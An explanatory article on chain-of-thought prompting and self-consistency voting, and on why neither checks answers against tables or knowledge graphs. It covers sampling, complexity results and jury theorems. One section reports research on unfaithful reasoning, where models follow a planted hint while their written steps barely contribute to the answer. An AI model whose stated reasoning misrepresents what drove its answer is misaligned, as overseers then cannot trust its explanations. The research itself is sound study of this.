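# Chain-of-thought and self-consistency prompting, and their limits in grounding conclusions in structured data

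## What are chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and grounding?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Self-consistency builds on this by having the model answer the same question many times, writing out its steps afresh each time. A program then returns the most common answer. Both methods date from 2022, when researchers tested them mainly on arithmetic, commonsense questions and small symbolic puzzles.

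People now use the same models on tables, databases and knowledge graphs, where the answer ought to depend on the data in the prompt. An answer is grounded when the supplied evidence supports it and it would change if the evidence changed. Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor self-consistency includes a step that checks the answer against the data. This often does no harm, since strong models usually read small tables correctly when the question is simple. But a model can produce tidy steps and a unanimous vote even when it recalled the answer from training instead of reading it from the data.

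### Language models and sampling

Large language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, as Anand, Ramesh and colleagues explain in their survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces all of the model's text, including its chains of thought.

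The program can always pick the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding, or it can draw a token at random in line with the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature (T) of 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. Either token can still be sampled at any temperature above zero, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

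The probabilities depend on the prompt and on the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A fact in the answer can come from the prompt or from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can reproduce when it isn't in the prompt. The output doesn't show which source a fact came from.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds on few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples before the new question. The paper adds a worked solution between each example's question and its answer. In its illustration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he gains 6 and has 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27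 when the example gave only the final answer. With the worked solution included, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. These written steps are the chain of thought, and each becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what comes next.

With eight such examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 56.9% of the grade-school maths word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. It solved 17.9% when the examples contained only questions and answers. The gain depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 4.1% with reasoning steps in the examples and 4.9% without them.

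Wei and colleagues warned that the method offers "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths". They read 50 chains that had led another Google model, LaMDA, to correct answers on GSM8K, and nearly all were sound. One of the exceptions answered a question about how many of 36 penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model worked out that 12 were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then gave 12 as its answer without subtracting. Faulty reasoning rarely reaches the right answer by chance when the answer can be any number, but they reported that this was much more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

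Later that year Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples. For the apples problem, their prompt would be the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model would continue with the chain of thought. A second prompt then joins the question, the chain and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

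Eight worked examples still did better than the generic sentence, at 48.7% and 93.0%. But the generic sentence saves labour because, as the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the original method requires the user to write a new prompt for each new kind of task.

### Self-consistency

Greedy decoding yields one chain, and one bad step can spoil it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed drawing many chains and letting the answers vote. For one question and a chosen number of samples N, the procedure runs as follows:

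1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt and sample N outputs at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each output, for instance the first number after "The answer is".
3. Count how often each answer occurs.
4. Return the most frequent answer.

In symbols, if the extracted answers are a₁ to a_N, self-consistency returns argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 when the i-th answer is a and 0 otherwise. The reasoning chains do not appear in the formula, so a program can discard them once it has extracted the answers.

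In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model must find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding produced 60 − 20 = 40, which ignores the second stop. One sampled chain computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, also getting 25. Self-consistency relies on the hypothesis that correct chains are more likely than faulty ones to reach the same answer.

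Suppose that 40 chains for this question gave 25 eighteen times, 40 twelve times and assorted other numbers ten times. Self-consistency would return 25. That is the plurality answer, the one that occurs most often, though it falls short of half. Agreement, the share of samples that give the plurality answer, would be 18 out of 40, or 45%. (Wang and colleagues write of a "majority vote", but their rule does not require a majority.)

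The main self-consistency experiments used 40 samples per question, at a temperature of 0.7 for PaLM. On GSM8K, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM went from 56.5% with a single greedy chain to 74.4% with a majority vote over the samples. This takes more computation because every sample is a full answer, although the researchers suggest that 5 or 10 samples capture most of the gain. A program must also be able to match the answers against one another, as it can with numbers or options from a list. Longer answers, such as paragraphs of legal advice, need a further rule for deciding when they agree.

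### Steps trained into the model

In 2022, users had to ask a model to write out its steps. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought without being asked. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, for example by reaching a correct answer. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and many others followed.

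The prompt matters less for models with built-in reasoning. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked several models 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times per condition, telling them either to think step by step or to answer directly. The step-by-step instruction raised the average scores of two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, by 2.9 and 3.1 points, but lowered Gemini Flash 2.5's by 3.3. Answers took 20% to 80% longer. Among models without built-in reasoning, the same instruction still added 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

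Worked examples can also lower accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, on GSM8K. It solved 83.8% of problems when the prompt held only the problem, and at best 74.2% when human-written worked examples came first. They attribute the drop to the model having to match someone else's style and format. Their control supports this explanation, since accuracy rose back to as much as 83.6% when the examples were solutions Mathstral had written itself. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model of similar size, instead improved from 67.3% with only the problem to 81.4% with the step-by-step sentence. Both models are small and no longer recent, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

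Developers' advice has changed accordingly. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for its o-series reasoning models, says that asking a model to think step by step is unnecessary and can sometimes hurt performance. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* still recommends encouraging the model to outline its steps when reasoning effort is set to "none", which turns off the built-in reasoning. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, does not support that setting, though some related models do.

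Self-consistency remains available throughout, because anyone can sample a reasoning model N times and count the answers.

### Structured data and what the model receives

Structured data is information stored with explicit fields and relations, as in tables, relational databases, knowledge graphs and coded records. The following table, for an imaginary workshop, lists real melting points and invented suppliers.

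| Metal | Melting point (°C) | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 29.8 | Orrin |
| Tin | 231.9 | Tessel |
| Lead | 327.5 | Orrin |

A knowledge graph stores the same facts as triples, each of the form subject, relation, object:

- (gallium, melts at, 29.8 °C)
- (gallium, has supplier, Orrin)
- (tin, melts at, 231.9 °C)
- (tin, has supplier, Tessel)
- (lead, melts at, 327.5 °C)
- (lead, has supplier, Orrin)

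Gallium and lead now meet at a shared entity, Orrin, so a program can find every metal from one supplier by following links.

A language model that reads text receives neither the grid nor the network. Someone, or some program, must first write the data out as a single sequence, a conversion known as linearisation. One version of the table would be:

`Metal | Melting point (°C) | Supplier ; Gallium | 29.8 | Orrin ; Tin | 231.9 | Tessel ; Lead | 327.5 | Orrin`

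The string keeps all the facts, but only punctuation and word order now show how they are structured. In a database, the figure 231.9 sits in a particular row and column, and a query can use them to fetch it. In the string, it is the fifth item after the headings, and the model has to work out from its position that it is a temperature and belongs to tin. This is easy with three rows but may not be with three thousand.

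A database query for the metal with the lowest melting point compares the stored figures and returns the matching row. A language model given the same data as text predicts likely text from that data and the question. Its chain of thought will often copy the right figures and compare them correctly, but no separate operation looks the figures up again afterwards. Self-consistency adds only a comparison between answers. Researchers have built variants that add a check to chain-of-thought prompting, which itself consists of the prompt and the text that follows. Anand and colleagues describe Chain-of-Knowledge, in which the model proposes a path through a knowledge graph, verifies it against the graph and then refines it.

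### Accuracy, agreement, faithfulness and grounding

The founding papers mainly measured whether the final answer was right. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) observes that such scores do not show which part of a reasoning process fails when the input becomes longer, noisier or inconsistent. Work on structured data needs more specific terms to describe these failures.

| Property | What it relates | How to test it |
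|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answer and the correct answer | Mark it against a key |
| Agreement | The sampled answers and one another | Count the share that give the plurality answer |
| Faithfulness | The written steps and what produced the answer | Plant a cue or alter a step, and watch the answer |
| Grounding | The answer and the supplied evidence | Change the evidence, and watch the answer |

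A model asked which metal in the workshop's table has the lowest melting point could correctly answer gallium by reading the figures or by recalling some chemistry. Swapping the figures for gallium and lead, then asking again what the table shows, can distinguish the two. Researchers call evidence altered in this way counterfactual data. The grounded answer is now lead, which is false of the real metals, so an answer can be grounded without being true. If all 40 sampled chains still end in gallium, agreement is 100% and the answer is right about the real metals, but it did not follow the table. A model asked who supplies tin has nothing to recall, so it must read the table or guess.

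Faithfulness concerns the reasoning steps, not the data. A common test plants a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the answer follows the hint, it counts as faithful when the chain mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds a finer measure by estimating, after each step, how likely the response is to reach the target answer. Without a hint, responses typically had at least one step that lastingly shifted this estimate by 0.1 or more, but with a hint, most had none. In one sampled response the estimate stayed near 1.0 throughout, so the written reasoning contributed almost nothing to the outcome. Even a chain that mentions the hint, and so passes the common test, can contribute this little.

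Wang and colleagues' paper includes an example in which sampled answers were correct and agreed with each other but were not grounded in data. The question was whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. Greedy decoding wrongly answered yes. Two sampled chains correctly answered no, and one of them cited populations of about 88,000 for the Georgia city and 95,000 for Albany, New York. The question came with no census table, so the model had to draw these figures from its parametric knowledge, and Wang and colleagues noted that they were not exactly correct. The errors happened not to change which city was larger. If most samples had recalled figures that reversed the order, the majority vote would have given the wrong answer, because the procedure never compares a population with a record. In 2022, Wang and colleagues called for further work to ground the reasoning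 that models generate.

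## Why does writing out steps change the answer, and on which tasks does it help?

Adding worked solutions to the examples in the prompt roughly tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K, even though the model's parameters stayed the same and the added text held no information about the new problem. Researchers have two main explanations. Writing out steps may let a model carry out a longer run of dependent operations than it could by answering at once, or the steps may connect facts that rarely appeared together in the training data. Both explanations imply large gains on some tasks and hardly any on others, which roughly matches experimental results.

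### Layers and written tokens

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines information from that position and earlier ones, then passes the result to the next layer. The top layer produces the probabilities for the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. The fixed number of layers limits how many operations in a single pass can each depend on the result of the one before.

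Suppose a model is given a row of five cups and fifty instructions for rearranging them, each acting on the order left by the previous one. If the model has to state the final order immediately, it must work through the whole list in one pass. If it writes down the order after each instruction, it only has to apply one rearrangement at a time. The written text serves as its memory, and each new token goes through all the model's layers in the next pass.

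Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers from scratch on a task of this kind. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Transformers that wrote out each intermediate order solved the task. A control group that received the same intermediate orders as extra training labels, but did not write them before answering, could not solve it well. The benefit therefore came from writing the steps and reading them back, not from the extra information in training. Shallow transformers in the control group did well on inputs of reasonable length when the task was to add numbers and take the remainder after division by seven, where order does not matter.

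### What the theorems prove

Several groups have proved what transformers can compute with and without a chain of thought. Their proofs compare a transformer to a circuit, a network of simple logic gates such as AND and OR. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, where gates may take any number of inputs and some take a majority vote. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

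Some ordinary mathematics appears to lie outside it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. They proved that for any fixed depth, and any width that grows polynomially with the input, some problem size defeats every transformer that answers directly. The proof assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe. With a chain of thought, five layers and a width that never grows are enough to work through an arithmetic expression of any length, one operation at a time. (To keep the proofs tractable, the numbers are remainders modulo a prime.)

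How much a chain adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a slightly idealised transformer gains as the number of steps grows with the input length n:

| Steps written | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
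| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time |

One of their examples, directed graph connectivity, applies directly to structured data. The problem is to determine whether a path of one-way links leads from one node to another, as when checking whether two entities in a knowledge graph are connected. Under standard conjectures, a transformer cannot solve this in general with no written steps or with only about log n of them. It can solve it with about n² steps by writing out an ordinary graph search.

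For any circuit with T gates, Li and colleagues construct a transformer that computes it in T steps, writing the value of one gate at each step. Their proof also explains why very short chains add so little. If a chain has only about log n tokens, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n, so a shallow circuit could check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one.

These theorems describe what some transformer could compute with suitable parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their positive results do not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps effectively. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM, for example, gained nothing from writing out steps on GSM8K. The impossibility results are also hard to apply in practice, because they concern inputs that grow without limit. Kurtulush (2026) calculated in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that one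 related bound would start to apply to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only at a prompt length of about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. Prompts in real tests have a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. The theorems identify a real bottleneck, but they can't be used to predict a model's score on a short word problem.

### Trained models without their chains

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how accurately a trained transformer can answer after losing its chain of thought. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. If a model's finished chain is replaced, before it answers, with text that doesn't depend on the chain, such as a row of filler tokens, the model's accuracy cannot exceed that ceiling, however it was trained. For example, if a model scores 90% with its chain on a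 task whose ceiling is 30%, erasing the chain lowers its accuracy by at least 60 percentage points.

They tested this on a harder version of the cup problem, in which the answer is one of 60 possible rearrangements and the ceiling is essentially chance, or 1.67%. Small transformers trained with a chain scored 100% at every length up to 128 rearrangements. With the chain erased, they scored between 1.48% and 1.88%. Transformers that never used a chain could follow about the first 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four layers and about 110 with eight. More layers let a model follow more rearrangements in a single pass, so a large model can answer many short problems without writing anything.

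Full-sized reasoning models also did poorly without their chains. Qwen3-32B, given the same puzzle in words, reached 62% on four rearrangements and 29% on eight when it could finish its chain. When filler replaced the chain, no model in the test exceeded 3%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, erasing the chain lowered the scores of four open models by 52 to 60 points. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points.

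Nobody knows the ceilings of these mathematics benchmarks, so the drops there cannot confirm the theorem as the puzzle does. Some of the loss could also occur because filler in place of the model's own reasoning is an unusual input. But four ways of erasing the chain gave results within 11 points of one another, so a quirk of any one replacement is unlikely to explain the loss. The models also kept some of their accuracy on MATH-500, between 13% and 33%, with the largest model keeping the most.

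Two further experiments show how the final answer depends on the finished chain. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's chain on AIME 2024, accuracy was 33%, and the retained half stated the correct answer for 38% of the problems. With three-quarters kept, the figures were 60% and 68%. Shuffling the sentences of a complete chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. Once the chain is complete, the model mostly has to find the sentence that contains the answer. The chain is therefore a weak place to catch mistakes, because an error in a late step usually reaches the answer unless the model notices and corrects it.

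### Facts that training kept apart

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit of writing out steps to how facts are spread across training text. For example, the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" needs only two facts, so extra computation doesn't obviously explain why steps should help. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages link France directly to the climate of its capital. If a model first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it can reach the answer through associations that are common in its training text.

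In terms of probability, suppose that a model knows A and needs C, and that B carries all of A's influence on C. Then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A).

If A and C never appeared together in training, the model has no direct evidence of how they are related, but it may have learned how each relates to B. Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through B gives a less biased estimate when the variables form a chain and the model has seen only neighbouring pairs. In their analysis, an ideal learner's direct estimate for a pair it has never seen is a uniform guess. Its estimate through the intermediate variables is a weighted average of the true probability, with weight λ, and the uniform guess, with weight 1 − λ. If the true probability is 0.9, the uniform guess is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, using the intermediate variables reduces the error from 0.40 to 0.12.

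The researchers then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each sample showed only some of the variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. When the samples showed clusters of variables that influenced one another, the models predicted the missing pairs much better if they wrote out intermediate variables first. Accuracy was about the same when the models generated those variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Writing out irrelevant variables did not help.

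Writing out steps helped little when each sample included almost all the variables. It was also unnecessary for pairs of variables that had appeared together in training, which the models could predict almost perfectly without it. In another condition, the samples grouped variables that had little to do with one another, so the models had no reliable links to chain. Their predictions drifted towards how often the target variable was true overall, whatever value the prompt gave for the other variable.

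These were tiny models in simple worlds, so the effect sizes don't carry over to commercial systems. But the account predicts that writing out steps should help a large model answer factual questions when it has learned each link but its training data rarely mentions the two ends together. It also predicts that steps will fail when a link is missing, as the imaginary workshop's suppliers would be without the table.

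### Flawed examples and empty steps

Li and colleagues point to experiments from 2022, by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh among others, in which chain-of-thought prompting still helped when the worked examples contained incorrect reasoning. Simply telling the model to think step by step also helped. They took these results to suggest that the form of the prompt matters at least as much as its content.

This is compatible with He and colleagues' results because the worked examples and the model's own chain serve different purposes. A flawed example still shows the model that it should write intermediate steps and roughly what they should look like. The model can then use what it learned in training to reason validly about the new question in that format. Its own chain has to contain the intermediate results because later tokens depend on them.

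Tests with meaningless steps support this reading. Wei and colleagues prompted a model to write a row of dots as long as the working it would have needed, and it did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the model extra tokens but no intermediate results for later steps to use. Filler can help on some tasks that a model can solve in parallel because, according to He and colleagues, it gives a single pass more positions to work with. It doesn't lengthen the sequence of operations that depend on earlier results.

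The experiments with flawed examples show that a model can learn to produce careful-looking steps from a prompt whose reasoning is wrong. For someone checking an answer against a table, a well-organised chain is therefore weak evidence that its contents are right.

### Mathematics, recall and code

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting brought strong gains mainly on mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, accuracy was almost the same with and without steps unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Such questions accounted for 95% of the total gain on the exam.

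An equals sign roughly identifies questions that call for calculation. Many questions without one depend mainly on whether the model learned a particular fact in training, and writing more helps little if it didn't.

Kurtulush found a similar pattern in 2026 with three models that have no built-in reasoning. In one condition the models wrote out steps, and in the other they had to answer directly, within 32 tokens on most of the benchmarks. The figures below give the percentage of correct answers without steps and then with them.

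| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

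Writing out steps added 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics benchmarks and no more than 4.6 on the exam and science questions. Kurtulush also found that direct answers became less accurate as a problem required more dependent steps, while chain-of-thought answers stayed nearly as accurate, as the computational account predicts. The results on code are harder to interpret because the same prompt helped the largest model and badly hurt the smallest.

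The near-zero gains on school science are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve, and Kurtulush notes that some questions may have been in the training data. The large gains on mathematics are measured against models that a token limit prevented from working anything out in writing, whereas a user who leaves out "think step by step" will often get the working anyway. The table therefore measures the benefit of writing out steps, which is much larger than the benefit of asking for them.

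That distinction helps explain why the instruction made so little difference to the reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested, which write a chain either way. Work on factual recall has since separated the effect of the instruction from the effect of the reasoning itself. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling four reasoning models to think step by step raised their recall on two datasets by an average of 0.8%. Forcing them to leave their reasoning empty made them perform 6.9% worse than by default.

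Reasoning helps a model recall facts, though far less than it helps with mathematics. This fits Prystawski and colleagues' account, in which writing a related fact makes the next one easier to recall. The chain still only brings out what the model had already learned because, as they write, reasoning "does not give us any new data from the world".

The same holds when the facts are in a table. If a model is asked who supplies the metal with the lowest melting point, it can first compare the three melting points and write "gallium", then look up gallium's supplier, Orrin. Splitting the question into two easier ones helps with the computation. But if the model wrongly writes "tin" in the first step, it can correctly look up tin's supplier in the second and still give the wrong answer, Tessel.

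## What does a majority vote over sampled answers measure?

A majority vote over sampled answers estimates which answer the model is most likely to give. More samples make the estimate more precise but don't make that answer more likely to be true.

### The sum over chains

Self-consistency samples a chain of thought r for a prompt x, then an answer a that follows from the chain. Many different chains can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

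P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(a | r, x).

In the bike-trip question, the correct distance is 25 miles, but greedy decoding gave 40. Suppose the model's chains have the following probabilities, counting different wordings of the same working as one chain.

| Chain | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 − 20 = 40 | 0.30 | 40 |
| 60 − 20 − 15 = 25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 60 − 15 = 45, then 45 − 20 = 25 | 0.20 | 25 |
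| Assorted other mistakes | 0.25 | Assorted other numbers |

The most probable chain gives the wrong answer, 40, with probability 0.30. Two other chains give 25, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.20, which add up to 0.45, so a majority vote over enough samples will return 25.

No program can list every chain and add up the probabilities, so self-consistency estimates the totals by sampling. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) points out that, by the law of large numbers, the share of samples ending in an answer approaches the model's probability of giving that answer as the number of samples grows. Forty samples give only a rough estimate, since an observed share of 45% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

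Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its chain. On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model scored 59.9% with raw probabilities as weights, 74.1% with length-adjusted probabilities, and 74.4% with a simple count. A simple count already favours probable chains because the model samples them more often. The length-adjusted probabilities were also close to one another, so they did little to separate good solutions from bad ones.

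### Two possible answers

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the chance that a majority vote returns the correct answer approaches 1 if that answer is the model's single most probable one, and 0 if some wrong answer is more probable.

Yes-or-no questions show how quickly this happens. If each sample has probability p of being right and N is odd, the majority is right with probability

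Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. With five samples and p = 0.6, the chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683. With p = 0.4, the same sum is 0.317. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of samples and to two imaginary tests, each made up half of easier questions and half of harder ones.

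| Samples | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 | Test A: half 0.6, half 0.4 | Test B: half 0.9, half 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.500 | 0.654 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.247 | 0.500 | 0.623 |
| 51 | 0.926 | 0.074 | 0.500 | 0.537 |

On Test A, the expected score is 0.5 however many samples the program draws. Voting makes the answers to half the questions much more reliable and the answers to the other half much less so, but the score alone doesn't show this effect.

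Test B's score rises and then falls because accuracy on its easy questions gains almost all it can within five samples, while accuracy on its hard questions keeps falling. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on high-school physics questions. A trial with three or five samples can therefore wrongly suggest that forty would score higher.

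### Several possible answers

With only two options, every error adds a vote to the same wrong answer. With more options, errors can split among several wrong answers, so the correct answer can win with much less than half the votes. List and Goodin (2001) proved in *Epistemic Democracy* that the correct answer only has to be more probable than each individual wrong answer.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly over six wrong answers, each has probability 0.1, and a vote over 40 samples returns the correct answer about 99% of the time. If one wrong answer has probability 0.5 instead, the same vote is right only about a quarter of the time. Accuracy from a single sample is 40% in both cases, so it can't show whether voting will help.

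This is why self-consistency depends on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that faulty chains tend to reach different answers. The hypothesis is plausible for arithmetic, where a slip can produce almost any number, but questions about structured data often have only a few possible answers. The imaginary workshop has two suppliers, so a model that names the wrong one for gallium will almost always say Tessel. Althoubi (2026) also found, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, that wrong answers matched more often when a model's reasoning mode was on.

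Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied, but it doesn't necessarily give the correct answer more votes. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 30 samples more often included a correct answer. The accuracy of the vote did not change, because the extra variety was in the wrong answers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters (to avoid ties) choosing between two options, one of them correct. If all the voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their votes are independent, then larger groups are more likely to reach a correct majority. The probability approaches 1 as the group grows, as in the table's column for p = 0.6. When the chance is below one half, larger groups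 are less likely to reach a correct majority.

Votes are independent in this sense if learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes can be dependent even when voters don't influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar can mislead most of them. Their votes may be independent given the testimony, but then each juror's chance of being right depends on that testimony and can fall below one half.

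*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that when jurors share the same evidence, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. That probability is usually less than 1. Extra jurors help the group interpret its evidence but don't add to it.

Repeated samples from a language model are independent given the question, because each run makes its own random draws. Liu (2026) notes in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that feedback between calls or reused server state could break this independence. Even when the samples are independent, they all come from the same model and prompt, so a question that is hard for one sample is equally hard for the others.

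This makes errors look correlated across a whole test. On Test B, a sample is wrong 35% of the time on average. If the first sample on a randomly chosen question is wrong, the second is wrong 53% of the time. This is because a question that produced one error is more likely to be a hard one, not because the first error affects the second sample.

### The effective number of votes

The correlation between two samples' correctness, ρ, measures how much of this repetition a test contains. If p_q is the chance that one sample is right on question q, and p̄ is the average of these chances, then

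ρ = Var(p_q) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

The correlation is 0 when all questions are equally hard. It is 1 when the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong. On Test B, the chances are 0.9 and 0.4, so p̄ is 0.65, the variance is 0.0625, and ρ is 0.0625 / 0.2275, or about 0.27.

Now pick a question at random, draw N samples and record the share that are right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, use the standard formula for how much this share varies:

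Var(share right) = [p̄(1 − p̄) / N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With no correlation, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. With positive correlation, it never falls below p̄(1 − p̄)ρ. The effective number of votes is the number of fully independent votes that would have the same variance:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Forty samples with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 40 / 12.7, or about 3, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of samples would be worth only 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

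All 40 samples still count in full when the aim is to estimate which answer the model is most likely to give to a particular question. The figure of about 3 applies when someone treats the samples as independent evidence about the correct answer, as Condorcet's theorem does.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the correlation for 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. At that average, 30 samples are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. Going from 2 to 30 samples raised the accuracy of the vote by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. To check the theory, they estimated how often each model gave each answer and used these frequencies to predict the accuracy of votes of different sizes. The predictions were off by about half a percentage point on average.

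These small gains understate what self-consistency can do, because the prompts told the models to give the answer first and then a brief rationale. Two models reasoned before answering anyway. Their correlation averaged 0.66, against 0.81 for the others. Voting over 30 samples improved on a single sample by 7.2 and 2.8 points for these two models, and changed the results of the others by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. Writing out steps first seems to leave more random error for a vote to remove.

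Using several different models reduces the correlation further, but some of those models can be less accurate. The five-model panel chosen most often by Fortuna and Bertalanič's selection procedure had a correlation of 0.37, which makes it equivalent to about two effective votes. It scored 83.2% on questions held back for testing, while its strongest member scored 86.8% alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that the best single model outperformed a panel of models acting as judges.

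### Agreement and evidence

Agreement estimates the largest P(a | x). It measures how concentrated the model's answers are, which depends partly on settings unrelated to evidence. For instance, when a model answers with a single token, lowering the temperature raises the expected agreement, even though the prompt is the same and the most probable answer may still be wrong.

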